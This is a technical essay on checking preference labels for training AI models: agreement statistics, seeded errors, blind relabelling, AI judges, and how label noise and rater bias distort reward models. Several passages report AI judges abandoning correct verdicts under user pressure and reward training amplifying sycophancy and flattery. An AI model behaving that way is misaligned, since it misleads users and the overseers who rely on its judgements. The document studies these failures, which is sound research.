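The table below shows how little agreement statistics may reveal. At first, 10% of outputs are defective and each rater catches 60% of the defects. Throughout, raters wrongly reject 1% of sound outputs, independently of each other. The acceptance rate later rises from 93% to 98% for one of three reasons: each rater catches only a tenth of the defects, a different tenth for each; all raters catch the same obvious tenth; or raters check as well as before, but the model produces fewer defects.

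| | At first | Less checking, different defects caught | Less checking, same defects caught | Better model, same checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Acceptance rate | 93% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Raw agreement | 93% | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| AC1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Agreement on rejections | 52% | 6% | 53% | 29% |

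Raw agreement and AC1 rise in all three cases, so an increase in either is no evidence of better work. Kappa and agreement on rejections fall sharply when raters catch different defects, which is a useful warning, but they also fall when the model improves and the raters are just as careful. When all the raters notice the same obvious faults and miss everything else, kappa and agreement on rejections end slightly higher than they started, even though raters now miss five in six of the defects they used to catch.

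Working time can narrow down the explanation. Shorter times alone are weak evidence that raters have stopped reading, because practice also makes careful raters faster. But someone who reads the outputs should still need longer for a 600-word answer than for a 60-word one. If times stop depending on length, or fall below what reading would take, the raters have probably stopped reading. The developer should also check whether anything else changed at the same time, such as the instructions, the mix of prompts or the display of a suggested verdict.

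Adding raters does not solve the problem of shared misses. Counts from two equally skilled raters give two equations, one for how often each rejects and one for how often both do, but there are three unknowns: the defect rate, the catch rate and the false rejection rate. A third rater supplies the missing equation, but it holds only if raters miss defects independently. Hard-to-see defects violate this condition because raters tend to miss the same ones. If no rater ever rejects a certain kind of defective output, it gets the same labels as sound outputs, and no agreement statistic can distinguish the two.

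## Checking labels against evidence independent of the raters

To find the defects that every rater misses, a developer needs evidence from outside the labels. Wu describes a scoring bug that distorted the ratings in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The bug was found only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

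Most developers don't have the resources to examine every label twice, so they check a sample. Checking the labels most likely to be wrong finds more mistakes per hour, but developers need a random sample to estimate how common mistakes are.

### What makes a check independent

A check is most useful when the checker has information the rater lacked, is unlikely to make the same mistakes, and does not know the rater's answer. When a tenant asks about a notice period, a second rater who skims the same two outputs could easily prefer the same friendly, wrong answer, even without knowing the first rater's choice. A checker who reads clause 14 of the lease before opening either output probably won't make that mistake.

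*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a protocol that meets some of these conditions. People verified preference pairs for a series of reward models. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but were not allowed to leave the verdict to one. The researchers trained the reward model on cheaper "silver" labels from AI models and used the human-verified "gold" labels to find its mistakes.

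Search results and program output are new information. However, AI models had also written a guideline on what to look for in each pair, and the human verifiers judged the pair by it. They could correct the guideline, but a person who starts from an AI's list of criteria may overlook whatever the list leaves out. Having verifiers judge each pair before they see the guideline would reduce this influence.

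### Seeded errors

To measure the catch rate, a developer takes outputs that experts have confirmed are sound, adds one known fault to each, mixes them into the ordinary queue and counts how many the raters reject. Anthropic ran this kind of test with its planted command. If raters reject 150 of 200 of these altered outputs, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 80%.

That interval treats each seeded error as an independent test. If ten raters saw 20 errors each and two of them caught none, the result would depend heavily on which ten people were working that week, and the real uncertainty would be larger than the interval shows. Spreading the errors over many raters reduces this problem.

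Most of the effort goes into keeping seeded errors rare. People miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so a queue full of seeded errors would make raters look more careful than they are. At one seeded error per 50 items, including 200 of them takes a queue of 10,000 items. Raters may also learn to recognise seeded errors, or tell each other about them, so the developer has to keep replacing them. The developer must also remove them from the data before training, or any that raters accepted will be used as examples of good work.

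Seeded errors make the estimated defect rate too low when they are easier to spot than natural errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, people caught 82% of mistyped values but only 31% of values that broke the definition rules. Suppose raters with these catch rates reject 3% of outputs, all of them defective. A developer who seeded only mistyped values would estimate the defect rate at 3.7% (3% ÷ 0.82). If the natural errors all broke the definition rules, the true rate would be 9.7% (3% ÷ 0.31).

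An AI model asked to invent 200 faults might produce many versions of a few. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared mistakes in mathematics solutions written by school students and by AI models imitating students. It represented the meaning of each mistake as a list of numbers and measured how far each mistake lay from its nearest neighbours. The average distance was 0.114 for the AI models' mistakes and 0.176 for the students', so the AI models' mistakes were more alike.

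Real faults make better seeds than artificial ones, so a developer can take defective outputs that experts found in the current model's work and put them back into the queue unmarked. The measured catch rate will probably still be somewhat too high, because a fault that no expert noticed can't become a seed.

### From a catch rate to a defect rate

With the catch rate known, the rejection rate R = 1 − A gives an estimate of the defect rate. In terms of R, the formula for the acceptance rate becomes R = qh + (1 − q)f, and solving for q gives

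q = (R − f) / (h − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For a batch with 97% acceptance, a catch rate of 15% and a false rejection rate of 1%,

q = (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.15 − 0.01) = 14.3%.

Of the accepted outputs, 12.5% would be defective.

The estimate is fragile when raters reject so little:

| Catch rate h | False rejection rate f | Estimated defect rate q |
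|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1% | 14% |
| 11% | 1% | 20% |
| 21% | 1% | 10% |
| 15% | 0% | 20% |
| 15% | 2% | 8% |
| 15% | 3% | 0% |

If raters catch 30 of 200 seeded errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate, h, runs from roughly 11% to 21%. The false rejection rate, f, matters even more and needs a separate test on outputs that experts have confirmed as sound. If raters reject two of 200 such outputs, the estimate of f is 1%, but the interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. At the upper end, the formula gives a negative defect rate. It gives no estimate at all when h and f are equal, as they are for someone who rejects at random.

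When raters accept nearly everything, it is often better for a developer to examine accepted outputs directly. If an expert reviews a random sample of 200 accepted outputs and finds 25 defective, the estimated defective share is 12.5%, with an interval of about 9% to 18%. This estimate doesn't require h or f for the original raters, but the expert's mistakes do affect it.

### Blind relabelling

In blind relabelling, the developer draws a random sample of items, removes the first label and any model suggestion, and gives the items to a new rater. A third person uses evidence to settle disagreements between the two labels. Each item costs at least as much to relabel as it did to label the first time.

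Agreement under blind relabelling can vary widely between datasets. When a second grader blindly marked 50 of the student answers in *RealMath-Eval* with the same marking scheme, 82% of the scores were identical and none differed by two points or more. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset 56% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between the dataset's own researchers and annotators. Low agreement does not show which label is wrong, or whether either is, so blind relabelling works best when the second person has more expertise or more time.

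In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tried to get reliable labels for which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question without an answer key. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers on each. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs assigned to a proposal did not discuss it with each other, which answers Krippendorff's objection to discussion and meant that each pair's scores could serve as a check on the other's.

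Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences held with "strong" confidence but 49% across all confidence levels, so discussion alone does not explain the gain. The 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons.

Recordings of the discussions suggest that a second look can settle only some disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 20% the cause was confusing text, an ambiguity about the prompt or ignorance of earlier work. But careful reading would not remove the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

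For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. According to their schedule, the scoring and discussion took about 90 researcher-hours and yielded 92 pairs, or nearly an hour of expert time per pair. The filter selects pairs on which experts are likely to agree, so a developer could not expect the same agreement on the pairs left out.

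### Estimating what two checkers both missed

Two blind checkers can provide a rough count of the defects that neither found. Suppose the first finds 30 defects in a batch and the second finds 40, with 20 in common. The second checker caught 20 of the first checker's 30, or two thirds. If the second catches two thirds of all defects, then 40 is two thirds of the total, and the total is 60:

estimated total = 30 × 40 / 20 = 60.

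Together they found 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 different defects, so both missed about 10. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many of them reappear in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that a defect missed by one checker is no harder than average for the other to find, which is rarely true. For example, a batch might have 100 defects, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and two checkers who each catch 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each finds 50, and they have 34 in common (32 obvious and 2 subtle). The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. The developer would conclude that eight defects had escaped both checkers, when the real number is 34. Defects of a kind that neither checker can recognise don't affect the estimate.

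Other problems push the estimate up. If each checker in the first example had also flagged ten sound outputs, with none in common, the estimate would be 40 × 50 / 20 = 100, so someone has to confirm the flagged defects before counting them. The estimate will also be too high if the checkers look for different things, such as factual errors and faulty code, because they will flag few of the same outputs. With two similar checkers and confirmed defects, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

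### Expert review with sources

An expert reviewer checks each label against a source and records the passage, rule or calculation that settles it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of review to six physics benchmarks (sets of test questions with reference answers). They assigned physicists questions in their own subfields. The reviewers first decided whether a question had one definite answer and whether the reference solution was correct. If both held, they judged the model's answer, allowing for equivalent forms.

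Of the 308 apparent model errors that the reviewers classified, only 19 were mistakes by the model. In 194 cases the question or the reference solution was faulty, and in 95 the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. One question asked for an energy to three decimal places without stating the formula it assumed, and two common conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. A developer who scores raters against a flawed answer key will mark down careful raters for disagreeing with its errors.

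On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They would not have seen a wrong answer that matched a wrong reference solution, so the review was much more likely to raise the model's score than to lower it. A check of preference labels needs to focus mainly on accepted outputs, because when raters accept 97% of outputs, most of the undiscovered mistakes are among the acceptances.

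Expert reviewers, like raters, should work out their own answer before they read the model's. Ansari and colleagues' reviewers derived their own solutions for CritPt, a benchmark whose official solutions they did not have. They could cover only 56 of its 70 problems because the team had too few people with the right expertise.

### Executable tests and proofs

Developers can check some outputs without relying on anyone's opinion. They can run a program against a set of tests, compare a number with a known value, or have software verify each step of a formal proof. Good tests take skill to write, but running them again takes little effort.

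Tests can miss faults, as those written by Wen and colleagues' evaluators often did. Keeping some tests out of training makes it harder for a model to learn only what the tests cover. A correct program may still be impossible to maintain, so passing a test shows only that the program is acceptable in the respect the test measures.

Automatic graders can also reject sound work. In one problem Ansari and colleagues examined, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader scored the model's answer zero. On PRISM-Physics, another of the six benchmarks, 74 of 100 sampled questions reached the reviewers because the grader had rejected every attempt. None of the 74 turned out to be a model error.

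To avoid this problem, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) converted the answers to 50 theoretical physics problems from formulas to numbers. It specified a value for each quantity, including some irrelevant ones, so that a model could not guess the result from the values supplied. Even so, two questions were found after the final runs to have left a convention open, and the answer key had to allow for the different choices.

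Proof-checking software leaves less room for dispute because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. It can't check whether the formal statement matches what the user asked, so a person still needs to compare the two.

### AI judges as verifiers

AI judges cost far less than experts and can examine every label. But a judge may miss the same errors as the model whose outputs it checks, and it may change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the outputs.

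Wu tested fifteen judges on 200 pairs of responses. Each judge chose a response and explained why. The experimenter then thanked it for choosing the other one and asked what made that response stronger. Nine judges almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. When Wu had the judges give only their choice, without reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false attribution, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges remained nearly perfect at rejecting it.

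Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter described the judge's choice correctly but called the other response much better and suggested reconsidering, the median judge switched in 91% of cases. (This median covers thirteen judges because a coding error spoiled the condition for two others.) Some of the pairs were close, and switching on those may be reasonable, but a judge that usually switches under pressure cannot confirm a rater's label. The models are no longer current, and newer ones may switch less often. A developer can avoid the problem by giving the judge each item in a fresh conversation, without the rater's label or any hint of the expected answer.

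Mao and colleagues tested whether AI judges can mark work when given the correct solution. Four AI models scored 224 exam answers from high-school students, using a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. They also scored 224 AI-written answers to the same problems. Human experts had marked both sets.

| Judge | Same score as the expert, students' answers | Same score as the expert, AI-written answers | Two or more points off, students' answers |
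|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% |

The blind human grader reached 82% on the students' answers, more than twice the best judge's figure. Many of the judges' large errors involved giving too much credit, which matters for labels from lenient raters. Among 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off, the most common problems were partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there (26 cases) and leniency towards gaps in the logic (20). Telling it to verify the answer before scoring raised the share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Rewriting difficult answers in a tidier style helped with only about one in nine.

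Preference labels usually concern AI-written outputs, so the higher figures are more relevant. Giving exactly the right score is harder than choosing the better of two answers, but even the best judge, which had the solution to work from, differed from the expert on nearly a third of the AI-written answers.

Judges did worse without a reference solution. On the 92 pairs in *TASTE*, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and every other model was within the range expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues put human accuracy at 77%. They estimated this by comparing each label with scores drawn from the two researchers in the other pair, who often had not both scored the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83% agreement.

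Swapping the order of two proposals changed a judge model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. By subtraction, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt, so it tended to pick the proposal the experts liked less in those pairs.

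One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argued that neither the researchers nor the model had enough resources to form a considered opinion, because the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and the model wrote little and could not search the web. Fable 5 did score higher with more effort, up from 48% at its lowest setting. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

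*TheoPhysEval* provides the opposite case. Experts contributed its problems along with unpublished solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

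GPT-6 Astra solved each problem without seeing the expert's answer, and a person investigated when the two answers differed. This is a much more independent check than having a judge read a finished answer and decide whether it seems right. It also costs under $3 per problem on average, far less than a second expert. It works only where two answers can be compared directly, and it would miss a mistake that the model and the expert both made.

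A developer who uses an AI judge should measure its catch rate and false rejection rate on items with known answers, as with any rater. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs are defective, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It flags 27 defective outputs and 97 sound ones. If the developer rejected every flagged output, nearly four in five rejections would be wrong. But a person who reviews the 124 flagged outputs can find 27 of the 30 defective ones while reading only about an eighth of the total. Reviewing a random sample of the other 876 shows whether the judge is missing more defects than expected.

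### Matching the check to the task

The best check depends on what could prove a label wrong:

| Task | Main check | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Code and calculations | Tests kept out of training, plus an independent solution by a strong model | Tests that miss cases or reject equivalent answers |
| Formal mathematics | Proof-checking software | A formal statement that differs from the question |
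| Facts, and questions about documents | Blind expert review that cites the source | Errors in the source or the reference answer |
| Advice and research plans | Blind relabelling by two pairs of experts, with discussion only within each pair | Assumptions that all the experts share |
| Style, tone and humour | Blind relabelling by new raters from the intended audience | Treating a minority taste as a mistake |

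Seeded errors can supplement any of these checks, because they measure whether raters are paying attention. When the task is a matter of taste, the error has to be one that nobody could prefer, since a choice between two decent responses doesn't show whether the rater was careful. If a user asks for a four-line birthday poem, the developer can pair an ordinary birthday poem with one written for a funeral. A rater who prefers the funeral poem probably didn't read it.

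Questions of taste have no external answer to check labels against, and substitutes tend to measure something else. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test AI models' taste in research, used how quickly papers collect citations. This doesn't depend on raters, but the researchers suspect the measure is flawed, and a paper can gain citations because its topic is fashionable. For the birthday poems, a developer can check whether raters make the same choice a week later and whether a new sample of the intended users divides in the same proportions. If 60% of the first group and 61% of the second prefer the funny poem to the tender one, the split probably reflects a real difference in taste, and the 40% who chose the tender poem did not make a mistake.

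## What unchecked labels teach a reward model

The flip rate is the share of comparison labels that are wrong, but the effect of those labels on the reward model also depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes at a flip rate of 10% mostly make the model's scores for good and bad outputs closer together. But if the mistakes all favour one kind of bad output, such as polished answers that contain a false statement, the same flip rate can teach the model to score that kind of output above better ones. Training the policy against those scores then makes such outputs more common.

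### Random flips shrink the score gaps

Suppose that careful raters prefer output a to output b with probability P, and that every label has the same chance ε of naming the wrong one. A label names a if the rater preferred a and no flip occurred, or if the rater preferred b and a flip did occur. The probability that a label names a is therefore

P' = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

With P = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, P' is 0.74. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the score gap equals log(P' / (1 − P')), so the fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Output a still has the higher score. As long as ε is below 50%, P' is above one half whenever P is, so the order of the scores stays the same.

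| Careful raters who prefer a | Score gap without flips | Labels that name a at ε = 10% | Score gap at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89% | 2.11 |

Flipped labels shrink the learned reward gap most for pairs in which one output is clearly better. At a flip rate of 10%, at least one label in ten marks the worse output as better, so the gap can't exceed log 9, or about 2.20. The reward model then can't score a disastrous answer as far below a mediocre one.

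Collecting more labels solves most of this problem, but the number needed rises steeply with the flip rate. At a flip rate of ε, establishing the order of a close pair takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is about 1.6 times as many at 10%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions. Performance followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, though less tightly, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise. Their simulated raters made errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, often on close pairs and rarely on clear ones, which is about the most favourable kind of error for training a reward model.

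### Systematic errors can reverse the order

Now take a question with one correct, plain answer and one wrong, polished answer. A share c of the labels comes from raters who check the facts and choose the correct answer. The other raters don't check, and choose the polished answer 80% of the time. The probability that a label names the correct answer is

c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.8c.

Suppose raters who don't check choose the polished but wrong answer 80% of the time. Most labels then name the correct answer only if c, the share of labels that raters check, is above 37.5%. If raters check 30% of the labels, only 44% of labels name the correct answer, and the fitted scores put the wrong answer ahead by 0.24. More generally, if raters who don't check choose the polished answer with probability s, the wrong answer wins whenever c is below 1 − 1/(2s). This threshold is half of all labels if they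 always choose the polished answer and one in six if they choose it 60% of the time.

Collecting more labels makes this error worse. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the better answer in the two examples:

| Labels on the pair | Random flips (74% of labels right) | Preference for polish (44% of labels right) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 39% |
| 25 | over 99% | 27% |
| 101 | over 99% | 11% |
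| 1,001 | over 99% | under 1% |

Developers often buy only one label per pair, but a reward model learns what the chosen outputs have in common across many pairs. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, while choices that favour polish all push the model in the same direction, so more data only makes its estimate of the raters' taste for polish more precise.

The flip rate can be the same in both cases. Suppose the polished answer is wrong in 10% of pairs and raters mislabel exactly those pairs. The flip rate is 10%, as in the random example, but the reward model can learn the wrong order for all of those pairs. Testing it on other labels from the same raters won't expose the problem, because a model that rewards polish predicts those labels very well.

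### When raters accept nearly everything

When raters accept most outputs, accept/reject labels also give the reward model few examples of bad work. If raters catch only 15% of the 200 defective outputs in a batch of 1,000, the model has just 30 such examples to learn from. If there are ten kinds of fault, that is an average of three examples of each, and probably none of the subtler kinds.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on accept/reject verdicts. A common one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If raters accept the whole group, no output is above average and the policy learns nothing from it. If outputs are independent and raters accept 97% of them, this happens in 78% of groups of eight (0.97⁸). If raters caught all the defects, they would accept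 every output in only 17% of groups.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what errors in such verdicts do to this kind of training. In their model, the direction of learning depends on a single number: the probability of accepting a sound output minus the probability of accepting a defective one. In terms of the catch rate and the false rejection rate, this is

J = (1 − f) − (1 − h) = h − f.

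When J is positive, sound outputs become more common, and errors in the verdicts mainly slow the process. When J is zero, no systematic learning occurs, and when it is negative, defective outputs come to dominate. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards.

Raters with the same 97% acceptance rate can have very different values of J. Raters who catch every defect in a batch with a 3% defect rate have J = 1, those in the example above have J = 0.15, and raters who reject 3% of outputs at random have J = 0. A positive J is only partly reassuring because the model uses one catch rate for all defective outputs. If raters catch most faults but accept polished errors more readily than plain correct answers, J is negative for polished errors, and training can make those errors more common even as average quality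 improves.

### What happens when researchers corrupt labels on purpose

Wu, whose participants defended choices they had not made, also measured how much label error it takes to degrade a reward model. Wu made five versions of a set of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the pairs. Wu then trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), several times on each version, and tested both on the same 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

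The average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses halved at 16.3% flips for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the figure that developers usually watch, barely moved at first. For the smaller model:

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Verdicts that differ from those of the model trained on unflipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
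| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

With 10% of the labels flipped, the model ranked about one pair in nine differently, but these changes produced agreement with the test labels almost as often as they removed it. Some may be ordinary variation between training runs. The correlation between score and response length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the model still tended to rank longer responses higher. Random labels can't have caused this tendency, so it must come from the network or its earlier training, and it shows more when the labels contain less information.

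Accuracy alone is not a sufficient test of a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy learns slowly if the reward model gives its outputs very similar scores, however accurately it ranks them. A smaller score gap is not harmful in itself, though, since a developer could widen it by doubling every score.

Wu also tested flipping a chosen 30% of the labels. Flipping the pairs with the largest score gaps left the signal largely intact, whereas flipping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. The smaller model changed 23% of its verdicts after the large-gap flips and 40% after the small-gap flips. Real mistakes are probably more like the small-gap flips, because raters err most often when the choice is hard. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise observes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce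 more disagreement, so a uniform flip rate describes preference data poorly.

An earlier study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), seems to contradict this. It compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that affect close pairs more, and found that all three did similar harm at the same flip rate. The results probably differ because of how often each close pair's label was wrong. In the simulations by Gao and colleagues, the better output of a close pair was always more likely to win than lose, so the labels ranked the pair correctly on average. Wu reversed every label on the closest pairs, which made the error systematic.

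*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) is harder to reconcile with Wu's result. It reports that flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences improved the reward model. A likely explanation is that many of those labels were already wrong, so flipping them removed errors.

Wu then used the corrupted reward models to select outputs. In best-of-N selection, a policy writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu did this for 200 prompts with up to 64 responses each, and judged the selected responses with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. When that model also selected the responses, the score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were flipped, and at 50% selection was no better than picking at random. But the corrupted models' own scores kept rising with N, so a developer who looked only at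 those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

As expected, the gain vanishes at 50%, where the labels are random. The judge is also a weak standard. It was trained on the same dataset, so it can't reveal biases in the original labels, and it naturally scores its own selections highly. Both reward models are tiny by current standards, and the dataset dates from 2022. Wu estimates that 10–15% of its labels were wrong before any flipping. This may be too low. If Anthropic's researchers and annotators made independent errors at equal rates, their 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%, though some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste. Developers therefore can't treat the 16.3% and 32.6% thresholds as safety limits for other datasets.

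### Why some studies call reward models robust

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and concluded that reward models still perform well until 30–40% of labels are wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, most of their models kept 90–95% of their best accuracy. These percentages overstate how much the models learned, because guessing gets half of all pairs right. A model whose best accuracy is 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing. One 7-billion-parameter model kept only 78.9% of its best accuracy on the helpful-and-harmless dataset, which may be close to guessing. Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as more labels were flipped, as the formula for P' implies.

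Gao and colleagues measured the policy itself, which they trained with direct preference optimisation on summaries and dialogue. They counted how often its output beat the original model's, as judged by a larger reward model that they treated as ground truth. Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy at a flip rate of 45%, but made it worse at 50%.

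Some systematic errors are harmless too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that is trained on seven-point preference labels and learns where raters draw the line between one point and the next. Shifting every label by one point, as if raters had used the scale differently, hardly affected the model's performance because it adjusted those lines. Systematic errors do lasting damage when they depend instead on a feature of the outputs, such as polish, that the reward model can learn to score.

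Work on automatically checked rewards supports the same conclusion. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs and rewarded them for passing tests. When they inverted all test results for a random 20% of groups, the main model scored within one point of its result with correct rewards, although the uncertainty was more than one point. Performance fell sharply at 40%. Inverting a group's results reverses the direction of learning for that group, so inverting a fraction ε of groups multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2ε, as in the derivation above.

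These errors were also temporary, because Plesner and colleagues drew new ones each time a problem came up. A program that earned a reward by mistake once would usually fail the next time. They did not simulate a checker that always repeats the same errors, which would be closer to raters who never check facts. When they replaced the tests with AI judges, which do repeat errors, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each judge had only one training run, and the smaller judge also made a different number of errors, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the type of error mattered.

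Other results conflict on how much noise is tolerable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, performance stayed close to normal with up to 30% of answers replaced, but Llama learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses at 20–30% noise and no safe threshold. A developer can't assume that a flip rate one model tolerates is safe for another.

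### Which way unchecked judgements lean

The polish example assumes that raters who don't check have a common taste. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provided early evidence for this. One group of paid raters scored outputs for overall quality, and another group marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The raters were paying some attention, because when they were shown a response to a different prompt, they scored it lower over 97% of the time. But a rater can notice that a response is off topic without checking whether it is true.

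Hosking and colleagues then told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, without showing raters the instruction. Raters missed factual errors that the researchers caught in their own careful marking, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68). This could partly be because good answers sound more confident, but the missed errors show that confidence also makes faults harder to notice. At the same rated quality, Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others. This only suggests that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways.

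Reward models learn some of these tastes and exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature while keeping the rest much the same, and then compared reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people. Across reward models and AI judges, the models chose the altered answer more than 60% of the time and disagreed with people in about 40% of cases. The strength of a feature had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) but a positive one with a reward model's (+0.36).

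Part of this probably comes from the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, the answer with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A reward model can use such imbalances as a shortcut. But Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test whether the shortcuts disappear when models are retrained on data without the imbalances. A preference for lists is also not always a mistake. Reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time on lists, compared with more than half the time on vagueness and jargon.

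### How training the policy amplifies a small bias

A bias that is barely visible in the labels can become common in the policy's outputs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for answers that agree with a user's false belief. Developers usually train the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from the original model. The ideal result is a policy that produces each output y with probability proportional to

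(original probability of y) × e^(β · r(y)),

where β sets how hard the developer optimises. If agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, even weak optimisation makes agreement more common. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average.

The polish example shows the size of the effect. With 30% of labels checked, the wrong answer scored 0.24 higher than the correct one. Suppose the original model gives the polished wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct one otherwise:

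| β | Share of wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no optimisation) | 20% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 74% |

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the gap doesn't affect it. With 16 samples, it would pick the wrong answer 97% of the time, and the correct one only when all 16 samples were correct.

In the theory of Shapira and colleagues, the average score depends on both how often and how strongly raters prefer an answer. Suppose 55% of raters favour the agreeing answer in nine comparisons, while 98% favour the correction in a tenth. The nine mild preferences add up to 1.8 on the log-odds scale, and the strong one counts for 3.9 in the other direction, so the correction scores higher. A few comparisons that nearly everyone checked can outweigh many careless ones. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit every preference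 exactly, neither of which developers have.

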